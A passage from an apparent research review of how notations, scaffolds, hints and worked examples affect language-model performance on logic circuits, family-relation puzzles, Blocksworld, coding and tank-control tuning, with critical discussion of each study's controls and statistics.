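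With the controller, the success rates on the "right of" task were 0.70 for Mistral, 0.85 for Phi and 0.75 for LLaMA. When the models predicted coordinates themselves, without the controller, the rates were 0.70, 0.60 and 0.70. When the controller was given the correct label and no language model was used, the rate was 0.70. Phi's labels can't have been better than the correct ones, so its three extra successes in 20 episodes probably reflect easier starting positions.

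Many episodes were easier still. Both markers start at random points in a square 800 pixels wide, and the task succeeds when the red one is at least 50 pixels to the right of the blue one. There is about a 44% chance, or 750² / (2 × 800²), that this is already true at the start. Phi's successful episodes averaged 0.85 steps, which fits this, since some of them must have needed no steps.

Ali and colleagues attribute the improvement to the system's design rather than the model's capacity. Their results support a benefit from the controller, which raised success by an average of 0.48 on two of the four tasks. However, the three models' similar scores show little about how the models reason, because the interface only let them choose among four labels. The same doubt applies to the industrial controller that Shu and colleagues tuned with four models, since its scaffold may also have left the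 models little to decide.

### Chemistry, geometry and music

In chemistry, a symbolic interface can present a molecule as a graph. *MoleCode unlocks structural intelligence in large language models* (2026) describes a language in which every atom and bond is a separate piece of text, so a model can add a methyl group by adding one node and one edge. Comparisons between model families more often use SMILES, an established notation that writes a molecule as a string of characters.

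*Enhancing Multi-Step Chemical Mechanism Prediction with Graph-Guided Preference Data* (2026) asked models to predict each step of a reaction. Gemini-3.1-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote valid SMILES notation up to 95% of the time, but often got the whole sequence of steps right in 10% of cases or fewer. Both families handled the notation well but the chemistry badly. A framework built around a model with specialist training got 41.8% of sequences right on one dataset. This rose to 48.1% when Gemini-3.1-Pro refined the framework's predictions, so the general model could contribute when another system had already done most of the chemistry.

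Even models from one developer can differ sharply in how well they handle the same notation. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) showed models two different SMILES strings for one molecule and asked them to match up the atoms. Of two OpenAI models, the reasoning model o3-mini-high got 52% of the questions right and GPT-4o got none right.

For geometry, *Euclid-Omni* (2026) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash the formal rules of a symbolic prover and asked them to propose auxiliary constructions, the extra points and lines that make a proof possible. Both models produced only modest gains and typically solved problems that needed at most one construction. As in the reaction study, the model families were most clearly similar in their limitations.

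Music provides a case of outright reversal. *Teaching LLMs Music Theory with In-Context Learning and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) gave ChatGPT and Claude examination questions with the scores written in four standard encodings. On questions about intervals, without teaching material in the prompt, the results were:

| Model | ABC | Humdrum | MEI | MusicXML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 46.7% | 43.3% | 60.0% |
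| Claude | 30.0% | 63.3% | 60.0% | 26.7% |

MusicXML was ChatGPT's best encoding and Claude's worst. Each percentage comes from only three trials per question, so the exact figures could easily change. Still, a researcher who tested both models only with MusicXML would have ranked ChatGPT far ahead, but would have ranked Claude ahead with any of the other three encodings.

### Failures that recur with the scaffold

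Coding agents offer better evidence that a scaffold can make different models behave alike, because their traces show how each run failed. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source scaffolds on the same 50 command-line tasks. They kept the instructions nearly identical and sorted the failures into categories. The table lists the main categories, with Qwen's count first and MiniMax's second.

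| Scaffold | Reasoning failure | Accepted a wrong solution | Ran out of time | Ran out of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 20 / 15 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 7 | 1 / 8 |
| OpenCode | 15 / 16 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 10 | No limit on turns |
| OpenHands-SDK | 3 / 1 | 6 / 8 | 5 / 6 | 6 / 6 |

Both models sometimes accepted a plausible but wrong solution with OpenHands-SDK, but never with Goose or OpenCode. Reasoning failures were rare with OpenHands-SDK and common with the other two scaffolds. In Goose, these failures typically involved stopping when stuck. Pass rates would not have shown this difference in how the systems failed, because changing the scaffold moved a model's pass rate by at most 8 points.

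Vats and Golev conclude that these patterns are "largely model-independent". The counts support this for OpenHands-SDK, but less clearly for the other two scaffolds. Vats and Golev characterise OpenCode by its timeouts and idle loops, although reasoning failures were its largest category with both models. OpenCode also had no turn limit, so its long runs could end only in other ways. With Goose, MiniMax ran out of turns eight times and Qwen once. Two models are also too few to show that a pattern will hold for a third.

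A scaffold can produce shared errors that have nothing to do with the subject. *It's Not the Capability* (2026) gave models coding tasks under increasingly strict instructions about procedure. Under the two stricter versions, 25 of the 26 failures by Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-122B were format violations, usually because the models added explanatory prose where the scaffold did not allow it. Two much smaller models failed differently, often by editing the wrong file. The formatting rule would have made the two stronger families look very similar to an evaluator who measured only whether errors coincided.

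*Pairing Matters* (2026) found that coding models have their own failure profiles, which remain visible across scaffolds. This partly conflicts with Vats and Golev's conclusion. The pairing of model and scaffold strongly affected how severe each weakness was. Getting stuck in a loop or using up the budget accounted for 95% of Qwen3-Coder's failures with SWE-agent, but only 32% with OpenHands. Among the models paired with SWE-agent, this share ranged from 25% to 95%, so sharing a scaffold did not give them the same profile. The two studies are compatible if a scaffold makes certain failures more likely for every model but each model starts from a different level.

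### Whether the models are alike anyway

Models might resemble one another regardless of the interface. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks with different designs and training data develop increasingly similar internal representations as they grow, because they all model the same world. Here, "representations" means patterns of activity inside the model, not the notation a person uses to write the problem. If this similarity extends to reasoning, different model families could solve a problem in the same way without a shared scaffold.

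Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested whether it extends that far. They ran 16 models from 8 families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and recorded the activity in every layer. To compare two models, they used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is close to 1 when both models arrange the same set of problems in the same pattern and close to 0 when the patterns are unrelated. They split each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model's answer would be correct.

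The average similarity was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Usama and Chang infer that models agree on how to encode a problem but not on how to reason about it. Other results support this. Pairs of models were more similar internally when they gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same answer (0.906). Untrained models with random weights were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so much of the similarity comes from their common architecture rather than anything they learned about the world.

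The inference about reasoning is less certain than the measurements. Low similarity in the later layers might partly reflect the models' different output vocabularies. Usama and Chang also report a similarity of 0.917 for "deep layers" in another analysis, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. Their study does show that internal similarity is a poor substitute for comparing what models do.

*Beyond Language* (Yuan and Su, 2026) found more in common between models. It studied five small models from three architecture families. Yuan and Su expressed 18 reasoning concepts, such as modus ponens, in six forms, including English prose, Python and mathematical notation. In each model they isolated ten dimensions of internal activity that varied with the concept and were largely unaffected by the form. These dimensions were strongly correlated between every pair of models (above 0.79). They also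 affected the output. When Yuan and Su replaced only those ten with the values from another form of the same concept, 90–96% of the model's leading predictions stayed the same. Across all dimensions, however, the form affected the models' activity much more than the concept did.

In mathematics, the subject most relevant to symbolic interfaces, Usama and Chang found that models were more alike internally on problems that most of them solved than on problems that most of them failed (0.89 against 0.76). The other subjects showed the reverse, though for common sense the difference was negligible. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so successful models have to use similar ones, and they expect the same of formal logic and symbolic manipulation. If they are right, models that succeed at a tightly constrained symbolic task would reason alike even if the interface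 contributed nothing. Such patterns can also persist when the scaffold changes. Ríos-García and colleagues tested scientific agents in two scaffolds, and scores declined in the same way from retrieval tasks to validation tasks in both.

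## Giving one model the same problem in different notations

Every symbolic interface puts a problem into some notation. To measure the notation's effect, an evaluator can reverse the comparison of model families by keeping the model and the information fixed and changing only the notation. If the scores then differ by more than they do between repeated runs, the notation caused the difference. The evidence comes from studies using logic circuits, family relationships and a block-stacking puzzle. It covers only how a problem is written, since none of these studies includes the permitted moves and checks of a full symbolic interface.

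Giving a model the same problem in different notations cannot show that the notation supplies the competence, because the model has to solve the problem in every version. If a model scores 60 with prose and 90 with equations, the 30-point difference is the effect of switching that model from prose to equations. It does not measure what share of the reasoning came from the equations, and it would be larger if the equations were compared with a notation that worked worse than prose.

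### Same information, different inferences

In *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, Larkin and Simon (1987) explained how notation can matter even when the information stays the same. They called two representations informationally equivalent if a reader can infer all the information in each from the other. The two are also computationally equivalent if any inference that is quick and easy from one is quick and easy from the other. A table of coordinates and a graph of the same points are informationally equivalent, but a person sees the highest point on the graph at once and has to search for it in the table. According to *Informational Equivalence but Computational Differences* (2024), the idea goes back to Simon's part in a 1970s dispute among psychologists over whether people have picture-like mental representations.

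How easy an inference is depends on the reader as well as the notation. Larkin and Simon give the example of Serbian and Croatian, which are almost identical in speech. Serbian uses the Cyrillic alphabet and Croatian the Roman one, so readers of each struggle with the other's newspapers. Diagrams are largely useless to physics students who have not learned to draw inferences from them. A chess expert sees a column of empty squares as an open file, while a beginner sees only separate empty squares.

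On this account, how useful a notation is depends on how well it fits the reader's methods. The ranking of notations by performance should therefore sometimes differ between model families with different training.

### Fifteen notations for one circuit

The circuit experiment by Yang and colleagues allows a check on two families. Their program generated random circuits with 5 or 6 inputs and 12 to 16 gates, in at most 6 to 8 layers. It picked each gate's type at random from AND, OR, NOT, exclusive-OR, NAND (a negated AND) and NOR (a negated OR), and wired the gates together layer by layer. It then set each input to 0 or 1 and calculated every gate's output. The question was always how many of the circuit's outputs would change if one named input flipped. The program wrote each question in fifteen notations and found the correct answer by simulating the circuit.

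| Notation | How it presents the circuit | Qwen3-32B (% correct) | GPT-5-chat (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | One formula per output, written in terms of the inputs | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Layered execution plan | Gates grouped by order of calculation | 95.00 | 99.17 |
| Lisp tree | Nested brackets, one tree per output | 93.75 | 92.50 |
| Netlist | Gates and their inputs, as in hardware design | 92.50 | 100.00 |
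| Graph adjacency | A list of nodes and a list of connections | 90.00 | 100.00 |
| Prose | A full description in sentences | 88.75 | 100.00 |
| Compact gate notation | Gates with one-letter types | 83.75 | 85.42 |
| Dependency chain | Gates as formulas with arrows | 73.75 | 79.17 |
| Reverse Polish | Inputs first, then the operator, without brackets | 71.25 | 72.08 |
| Dataflow | Gates as stages in a pipeline | 45.00 | 85.42 |
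| Matrix | Connections as a grid of 0s and 1s | 27.50 | 32.50 |
| Constraint satisfaction | A list of variables and the constraints on them | 21.25 | 21.25 |
| Partial truth table | Input values and a record of gate evaluations | 21.25 | 21.25 |
| Petri net | Gates as transitions between places that hold tokens | 13.75 | 20.83 |
| Signal trace | The values entering and leaving each gate | 12.50 | 20.42 |

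Prompt length does not explain these differences. With Qwen, Boolean expressions took 253 tokens on average and Reverse Polish took 274, yet Qwen scored almost 29 points lower on Reverse Polish. Prose and Petri nets both took about 1,000 tokens, but their scores were 75 points apart.

Much of the agreement between the two families concerns which notations fail, not which work best. Across all fifteen notations, the rank correlation between the families is roughly 0.91, where 1 means the orders are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated. Yang and colleagues take this consistency as support for a universal claim about notation. But the same ten notations did best with both models, and among those ten the correlation falls to 0.69. Among Qwen's best six there is no positive correlation. The Lisp tree came third with Qwen but was the worst of the six with GPT, while prose came sixth with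 Qwen and tied for first with GPT.

GPT answered every question correctly in four notations, so its scores do not show which of those four suits it best. Qwen scored 45% in the dataflow notation and GPT scored 85%, which is clearer evidence that a notation can suit one model better than another. On these results, an evaluator could warn against several notations for both families, but could not use Qwen's scores to choose the best one for GPT.

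### Whether the notations carry the same information

The experiment isolates the effect of notation only if all fifteen versions of a problem contain the same information. Yang and colleagues assume they do, but several of the versions they print of one circuit do not.

The signal trace leaves out the wiring, and the partial truth table may do the same. The table shows the input values and follows the gates' evaluation, but a record for one set of inputs does not determine what happens with another unless it also shows which signals enter each gate.

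Some of the other notations keep the wiring but obscure what the gates do:

- In the compact notation, N stands for NOT, NAND and NOR, so an N with two inputs could be either of two gates.
- Reverse Polish notation does not mark how many inputs a gate takes. In the printed formula for output G14, four values come before the first OR, which uses only the last three.
- The dependency chain writes a NAND gate as "NAND(¬(G0 ∧ IN_2))". Read literally, this negates twice and gives an ordinary AND.
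- In a standard Petri net, a transition fires only when every place that feeds it holds a token. A reader who applied that rule to the printed OR gate would treat it as an AND gate.

The two families may agree because of these flaws in the conversions, and not because the same notations are easy for both. If a notation misstates some questions or leaves them undecidable, any capable model will get roughly the same ones wrong. The two models scored within 6 points of each other with the compact, Reverse Polish and dependency-chain notations. GPT scored at least 99% with five other notations but at most 86% with these three.

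The lowest scores are also odd, because they seem to be worse than chance. The printed circuit has two outputs, so the answer can only be 0, 1 or 2. If the other circuits are similar, random guessing would be right a third of the time. Both models scored below that with five notations, though GPT only just did with the matrix. A model that merely found a notation difficult should do about as well as guessing, so the cause was probably more systematic, such as a misread rule or an answer in an unexpected format.

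Conversion can also make a problem easier. In the printed circuit, the correct answer is that flipping input IN_3 changes nothing, because IN_3 and its negation feed the same OR gate, which therefore always outputs 1. A solver working from the netlist has to notice that gate G7 negates IN_3 and that gate G10 combines G7's output with IN_3. In the Boolean version, the solver can see this directly in the expression "IN_3 ∨ ¬IN_3", because the conversion program has already done the substitution. The program also removed the gates that reach no output. Larkin and Simon describe the same effect in geometry, where a person drawing a diagram makes some of the inferences in the process, and the reader can then see the results on the page.

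The order of the gates may help too. The netlist puts each gate after all the gates that feed it, so a reader can calculate every value in one pass. Yang and colleagues attribute the strong results for Boolean expressions and Lisp trees to this kind of ordering, which they say the graph notation lacks. But the graph they print lists its connections in the same order as the netlist. They also explain the Boolean result by saying that each gate's definition refers back to earlier gates, but the Boolean version has no intermediate gates. Shuffling the gates in the netlist would show how much the order matters, because the circuit would stay the same.

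An evaluator can check that the notations are equivalent before running any model. For each notation, the evaluator writes a short program that rebuilds the circuit from the text alone and answers the question. If the program needs extra assumptions, the notation has lost information. Assumptions that a practitioner would share, such as the usual meaning of ∧, are harmless, but the evaluator needs to tell the model about any others.

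### How many circuits lie behind each percentage

Yang and colleagues describe a set of 100 questions, but every Qwen score is a multiple of 1.25%, and every GPT score is a multiple of one third of 1.25%. These scores fit a set of 80 questions, with three runs for GPT. Qwen's 88.75% with prose would then mean 71 correct answers out of 80, with a 95% interval of about 80% to 94%. The scores for the Lisp tree, the netlist and the graph all fall within that interval.

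The advantage of Boolean expressions over prose is better supported. Qwen made no errors with Boolean expressions, so it solved all nine of the circuits that it got wrong in prose. Chance would produce such a one-sided result about once in 250 times. Some of the advantage may come from the simplification done in the conversion. The counts are slightly uncertain, because the paper's main table gives 90% for the graph notation and 13.75% for the Petri net, but the paper gives 86.7% and 11.7% elsewhere.

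Yang and colleagues also averaged Qwen's final-layer activity over all the tokens in each prompt. The averages formed fifteen tight clusters, one for each notation, and differences between notations accounted for 96.8% of the variance. They see this as direct evidence that performance depends on how knowledge is expressed and not on what the model has learned. But the clusters were just as tight at the embedding layer, before the model had combined any of the tokens, so they may largely reflect the notations' different characters. Such clusters also don't rule out a method shared across notations. Yuan and Su found that a few dimensions can carry the same concept across several forms even when form dominates the overall activity.

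### Familiar words and invented symbols

Changing the vocabulary is a smaller step than changing from prose to a matrix, but it can still have a large effect. *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (Tang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), an early demonstration, gave GPT-4 facts and rules about families and asked whether certain conclusions followed. GPT-4 was right 91.1% of the time when the relations had ordinary names and 67.6% when they had labels such as "r1". In a companion test with ordinary names, removing the rules made almost no difference (90.4% without them, 90.0% with them). GPT-4 already knew the rules that go with a word like "mother", so the ordinary names gave it information that the labels did not.

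Pashby (2026), in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, narrowed this difference by defining the invented symbols in plain English. He generated 500 small family networks and wrote each one in both familiar words and invented symbols. In one example, the familiar version states that Julia and Ben are siblings and that Ben is Eric's parent. The invented version defines "nuk(x,y)" as "x is a parent of y" and "wug(x,y)" as "x and y are siblings", then gives nuk(Ben,Eric) and wug(Julia,Ben). Both ask for Julia's relationship to Eric, and the answer is "aunt". The models answered first without visible reasoning, then with a budget of 512 reasoning tokens.

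| Model | Familiar words, no visible reasoning | Invented symbols, no visible reasoning | Familiar words, 512 tokens | Invented symbols, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6% | 29.0% | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8% | 70.2% | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2% | 86.2% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4% | 93.0% | 96.8% | 95.4% |

Without visible reasoning, the gaps were 35.6, 26.6, 12.0 and 5.4 points, all very unlikely to be due to chance. Gemma 4 26B, for example, solved 135 networks only in familiar words and 2 only in symbols. With 512 tokens of reasoning, no gap was larger than 1.4 points, mainly because the first three models' scores with symbols rose. The table overstates the improvement for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 26B because their first two scores come from a later run with stricter limits. Under the original settings, which match the 512-token runs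 more closely, their gaps were 32.4 and 15.4 points, and their scores with symbols rose by 45.0 and 16.2 points rather than the 55.8 and 28.4 calculated from the table.

A little reasoning was sometimes worse than none. With a budget of only 32 tokens, every model did worse on the symbols than it had under the original settings without a budget. Pashby suggests that this limit may cut a model off before it finishes working.

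The size of the gap also depended on what the models had to produce. Only 253 of Qwen3.8-27B's 500 answers to the symbolic version were on the list of accepted relations, compared with 394 for the familiar version. Part of its gap may therefore come from naming the relation wrongly after working it out correctly. In a harder set of problems, Gemma 4 31B's gap was 35.6 points when it had to find the right word unaided and 4.0 points when the prompt listed the fifteen possible answers. For Qwen3.8-27B, the same list turned an 11.6-point advantage for familiar words into a 9.8-point advantage for symbols. A symbolic interface that lists the permitted moves gives similar help, so it could hide a difficulty with the notation or even reverse the gap.

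Pashby's comparison still varies more than the notation. The definitions make the symbolic prompts longer, and the facts sometimes appear in a different order. The obvious explanation for the gap is that a model must translate the symbols into familiar words before it can reason with them. Pashby tried to test this by telling models not to translate, but they translated anyway.

### Renamed actions in Blocksworld

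A model that copes with unfamiliar symbols once it has room to reason may change how it represents them internally as it reasons. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) looked for such a change in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model released in March 2025. They used Blocksworld, a classic planning puzzle in which a solver rearranges blocks with four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. The "Mystery" version replaces the action names and the terms for the blocks' positions with unrelated words, so "pick up" might become "attack". A model can face a similar problem when tools are renamed after its training.

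QwQ solved 96% of 300 puzzles in ordinary Blocksworld and 35% in the best-known Mystery version. The drop could be due to the new words, the way the prompt presents the rules, or both. The ordinary prompt explains the rules in everyday sentences, while the Mystery prompt lists the facts that each action requires, makes true and makes false.

Comparing sets of replacement words is a better test of vocabulary, because the structure of the puzzle and its rules stays the same. The results still ranged from 5% with gardening terms such as "plant" and "harvest" to 48% with a set that included "banish" and "unmask". Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that words that belong together are harder to reinterpret. The gardening terms fit this explanation, as does a set built around "open" and "close" (also 5%). But a set of cooking terms scored 27%, about the same as invented words such as "flixate" and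 "grample" (29%).

Random strings of letters gave the best result, 65%, because the model recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld and translated the strings back into the standard actions. It used about 2,000 tokens instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. An evaluator who uses random strings to remove familiarity may therefore end up testing whether the model has seen the puzzle before.

To see how the model adapted to the other names, Kharlapenko and colleagues recorded its internal activity whenever it wrote the name of an action. Early in a run, the activity for "attack" had little in common with the activity for other words that replaced "pick up". As the reasoning went on, the activity for these words, which all had the same role, became more alike, and the similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens.

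They then tested whether this adaptation helps solve the puzzles. They took the later patterns from successful runs, averaged them over the different sets of names, and blended them into the early part of new runs. At the best layer, accuracy rose by an average of 1.8 points, while random patterns at the same layer lowered it by 0.4. But the evidence is weak, because only three of the eight combinations of layer and pattern that they tested for statistical significance passed the 5% threshold, and they did not correct for the number of tests.

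QwQ's base model, which lacked QwQ's training in reasoning, showed a similar convergence when it processed text QwQ had written. Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that the ability to adapt is common to language models, and that reasoning models benefit because they write enough text to use it. The notation does not supply this ability. The Mystery prompt contains everything needed for a solution, and QwQ solved it 35% of the time, but Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved none of the same puzzles in the same words.

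## Checking whether the scaffold already contains the answer

Besides a notation, most scaffolds contain material that somebody wrote for the task, such as hints, worked examples and procedures. In writing it, that person may have solved much of the problem. To find out, an experimenter can run altered copies of the scaffold with the same model, then run the original scaffold with something much simpler in place of the model. The evidence comes from studies of mathematics hints, programming, industrial control and simulated environments. None of these studies tests a full symbolic interface, though the control and simulation studies come close because they give the model a structured description of a domain and accept replies only in a fixed form.

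### Five controls

| Control | What the experimenter changes | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Empty block | Keeps the layout of the added text but removes its content | Any well-formed block would have helped |
| Misleading version | Puts plausible but wrong content in the same layout | The model ignores the content |
| One component removed | Deletes or neutralises one part and keeps the rest | Some other part produced the gain |
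| Neutral examples | Replaces an example's values with ones that do not point to an answer | The model copied the example |
| Simple rule | Runs the task with a fixed rule in place of the model | The result needs no capable model |

Removing components, neutralising examples and substituting a rule all test whether the scaffold contains the answer. Substituting a rule can also show that a task is too coarse to require reasoning. None of the five controls can show whether models are alike because of their training.

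### An empty block of the same shape

When a strong model reviews a weaker model's draft and the score rises, the draft may have helped, the request to review something may have helped, or the strong model may simply have solved the problem again. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving*, separated these with four conditions. The weaker model answers alone, with accuracy x₁. The stronger model reviews that answer (x₂), answers alone (x₃), or reviews an empty draft (x₄). For a multiple-choice question, the empty draft consists of two generic reasons and an answer letter. For a programming problem, it is a valid piece of code that does nothing. The total gain then splits into three parts:

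x₂ − x₁ = (x₃ − x₁) + (x₄ − x₃) + (x₂ − x₄)

Here x₃ − x₁ is the stronger model's advantage when both models work alone, x₄ − x₃ is the effect of reviewing an empty draft, and x₂ − x₄ is the effect of the draft's content.

On 198 graduate-level science questions, having the stronger model review the weaker model's draft raised accuracy from 61.6% to 79.3% in one pair of models. The stronger model's own ability accounted for 14.6 points of that gain. The draft's content added 4.5 points and the empty draft subtracted 1.5, but neither effect was statistically reliable. On 1,054 programming problems, the empty draft raised accuracy by 25.9 points in one pair of models and 42.9 in the other, and replacing it with the weaker model's code lowered accuracy by 3.1 and 7.9 points. Without testing an empty draft, an evaluator could easily have concluded that the stronger model was making good use of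 the weaker model's code.

Ning and colleagues suggest that the empty code led the stronger model to complete a submission, with the right wrapper and input handling, instead of solving the problem in free form. If so, much of the gain came from producing programs that run, not finding better algorithms. The instructions also account for part of the gain, because the prompt asks for a review only when there is a draft.

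In *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary*, İşcan (2026) applied the same idea to a long programming prompt. The prompt tells the model to treat its program as a conjecture and attack it with severe tests, as the philosopher Karl Popper recommended for scientific theories. One control kept the prompt's headings but deleted the procedure under them. A second, placebo control was as long as the full prompt but contained ordinary programming advice. A very small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, had eight attempts at each of 164 problems.

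| Prompt | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|
| No added prompt | 34.8% |
| Full prompt | 56.7% |
| Headings only | 56.7% |
| Placebo | 54.3% |

The full procedure gave no detectable improvement over its headings alone. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, all four versions scored between 95.1% and 96.9%, which left almost no room for a difference. The small model solved 37.2% of the problems in a single attempt with the full prompt, more than it solved in eight attempts with the plain prompt. With the plain prompt, it was therefore probably failing at something basic, perhaps at returning code in a form that the grading program could extract.

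These figures come from running the programs against unit tests. When İşcan used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge instead, it gave 10 of 20 points for substance to a text that contained the prompt's terms but no code or procedure. Real outputs from the same version of the prompt averaged 14. An empty-block control is of little use if an output can earn points just by repeating the block's terms.

### Misleading hints and the matched-control protocol

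A model that does equally well with right and wrong content is probably not using the content. The matched-control protocol of He and colleagues, described earlier, compares mathematics hints across five conditions, including two kinds of wrong content. The hints name mathematical concepts, and the format-only condition is the natural baseline.

| Condition | What accompanies the problem | What a difference from format-only indicates |
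|---|---|---|
| No scaffold | Nothing | The effect of having a block at all |
| Format-only | A block shaped like a hint, without the concept | (Point of comparison) |
| Helpful | A concept that applies | The value of relevant content |
| Misleading | A plausible concept that does not apply | How easily irrelevant advice diverts the model |
| Wrong fact | A false statement | How far the model relies on what the block states |

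Each problem comes in three randomised versions that require the same reasoning. A hint can help with one version by luck, so He and colleagues distinguish an average gain on individual questions from a stable gain that holds across the versions of a problem. By the stable measure, helpful hints beat the format-only block in most of the nine settings tested, but the average gain was only 1.22 points, or about 24 problems in 2,000.

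He and colleagues treat this figure as a diagnostic comparison rather than a pure measure of what the hint's meaning contributes. This caution is sensible because an empty block might distract a model, which would make the helpful hint look better than it is. A small gain could also mean that the models already knew most of the concepts, so it doesn't show that hints are useless to a model that doesn't know those concepts.

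Some scaffolds mislead the model by accident. *Scaffolding, Not Stronger Reasoning* (2026) tested "skill cards", short procedures distilled from earlier solutions, which a program retrieves for each new mathematics problem. Random or poorly matched cards tended to make GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the study, change right answers to wrong ones. Many failures came from cards that only partly applied and introduced a different convention or an unnecessary caveat. GPT-5.5 was clearly using the cards, even when they made its answers worse.

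*SkillsBench* (2026), a test of reusable written instructions for agents, describes a similar problem with instructions that models wrote for themselves. A mistaken assumption in these instructions could determine the agent's whole result. In one task, the model's instructions treated measurements as millimetres, an assumption that the expert-written instructions specifically warned against.

### Removing one component at a time

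The skill cards also provide a direct test of whether a scaffold contains the answer. With all the cards available, accuracy rose by 10.4 points for GPT-4o-mini, 4.2 for GPT-5.4 and 0.6 for GPT-5.5. When the experimenters removed the exact source cards, which were derived from the test problems themselves, the gains disappeared, and GPT-5.5 fell to 2.6 points below its score without any cards. The benefit of this supposedly reusable memory had therefore come largely from cards based on the test problems.

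Benchmark designers can prevent the most obvious leaks. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) requires each set of instructions to serve a class of problems, and it hides reference solutions and grading code from the agent. The first requirement excludes the answer to a particular task but still allows a procedure that solves every task in the class. In *SkillsBench*, an audit of twelve runs found that the clearest success for self-written instructions was due to leakage rather than a reusable method.

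An ablation is more informative when the experimenter can check the output completely. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) had a model write a program that simulates an environment, which a separate planner then used to choose actions. In their Block environment, a gripper moves along three columns of numbered blocks, and only the column it is at is visible. The prompt contained an English task description, recorded demonstrations, and a code scaffold with class names, comments and templates. They removed or changed parts of this prompt and compared each resulting program with the true environment on all 423,360 state-action combinations.

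| Change to the prompt | Programs | Exactly correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 36% |
| English description replaced by a neutral sentence | 10 | 10% |
| Comments and documentation removed | 10 | 0% |
| Class names replaced by generic ones | 20 | 55% |

Replacing the description did more damage than removing the comments, although the comments look even more important by this measure. Without comments, 70% of the programs still predicted every movement correctly and failed only because the reward function returned its result in the wrong form. With the description replaced, only 30% of the programs ran at all. Generic class names had no detectable effect, since the 55% is within the range of chance variation around 36%.

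Six and colleagues conclude that the description carries most of the information about how the environment works. The Block numbers alone are weak support. Only one of ten programs was correct without the description, but chance would produce a drop that large about one time in ten. In another set of single calls on Block, they also count 44 exact programs out of 50, which is hard to reconcile with 36%. Their grid-world experiments support the conclusion better. In one, the agent must find the single gap in a wall of lava, and the full description mentions both the wall and the gap. The average reward was 0.594 with the description and 0 without it. Rewards were also lower without a description in the three other grid worlds in that comparison.

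Names other than class names can also help the model. When the experimenters replaced the meaningful names of objects and environments with less informative labels, performance fell across the grid worlds. A symbolic interface that uses names like "lava" or "key" gives the model information, even if its notation looks formal.

### Four tanks and an example that pointed to the answer

*Numbers Beat Words* argued from similar results across four models that the scaffolding provided a benefit. Unusually, it also tested this explanation with most of these controls. Shu and colleagues simulated a plant with two pumps, two upper tanks and two lower tanks. Each pump feeds one lower tank directly and the other through an upper tank. The indirect route is stronger, so pump 1 mainly raises the level in lower tank 2, and pump 2 mainly raises the level in lower tank 1. The controller has to raise one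 of these levels while lowering the other, although each pump affects both.

Each pump has its own control loop, which sets the pump's voltage from the current error in one level and the error accumulated so far. Two numbers, called gains, determine how strongly the loop responds to each, so tuning the plant means choosing four gains. The cost of a choice is

J = IAE + 0.75 × TV

where IAE adds up how far the levels are from their targets during the run, and TV adds up how much the pumps change speed. Lower is better. Leaving the plant uncontrolled costs 22.7, and Shu and colleagues count anything below 20 as the good region.

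In each of 18 rounds, the main model, Qwen3-14B, proposed four gains and received the resulting cost. When it received only the costs, it ended at 29.7, worse than no control. The scaffold added three things: a written summary of how strongly each pump affects each level, a statement that the best controller emphasises one loop, and an example of the required reply. With the scaffold, ten runs with different random seeds averaged 16.9 (11.6 for tracking error and 0.75 × 7.0 for pump movement), and all ten were in the good region. Single runs of three other open models scored 13.6, 14.3 and 15.4. Llama-3.1-8B made one loop dominant, while the other three models made the opposite loop dominant.

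The advice to emphasise one loop is an obvious way the scaffold could give away the answer. When Shu and colleagues removed that sentence, three runs scored 16.6, 17.0 and 16.8, almost the same as before. They first took this as evidence that the model had inferred the uneven structure from the measurements, but a reviewer pointed out that the example reply was still there. The example gave the first loop gains of 200 and 10 and the second loop gains of 8 and 0.5, a ratio of 25 to 1 between the main gains. The model had stayed close to these numbers. In all ten original runs, its main gains lay between 6.5 and 210 and its gains for accumulated error between 0.4 and 10.

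They then removed the sentence and changed the example to 50 and 1 for both loops. In five runs, the ratio between the main gains ranged from 1.0 to 4.0, compared with 20 to 29 under the original prompt. The average cost fell to 13.86, so the controllers were better on average, though they varied more from run to run. The original example had made the model's answers consistent but had kept it from finding better ones.

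In this control, the model still did much better with the scaffold than without it (13.86 against 29.7), but the results no longer supported the claim that it had worked out which loop should dominate, and Shu and colleagues withdrew that claim. The new example may not be neutral either, because its gains of 50 and 50 could steer the model toward the best controller found for this plant, which has main gains of about 34 and 38. Testing several examples, including one with the original values swapped between the loops, would show how closely the model's answers follow the example it is given.

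The summary of the measurements also supplied some of the reasoning, because whoever wrote it had already picked out which effects were large. When the model received the raw table of numbers instead of phrases such as "raises h₂ strongly", its cost ranged from 18.6 to 27.1. The table contains all the measurements that the phrases do.

### Replacing the model with a rule

The study's final comparisons add a second stage, in which a local optimiser adjusts the four gains in small steps until the cost stops falling. The headline figures mix scores from before and after this stage, which are not comparable.

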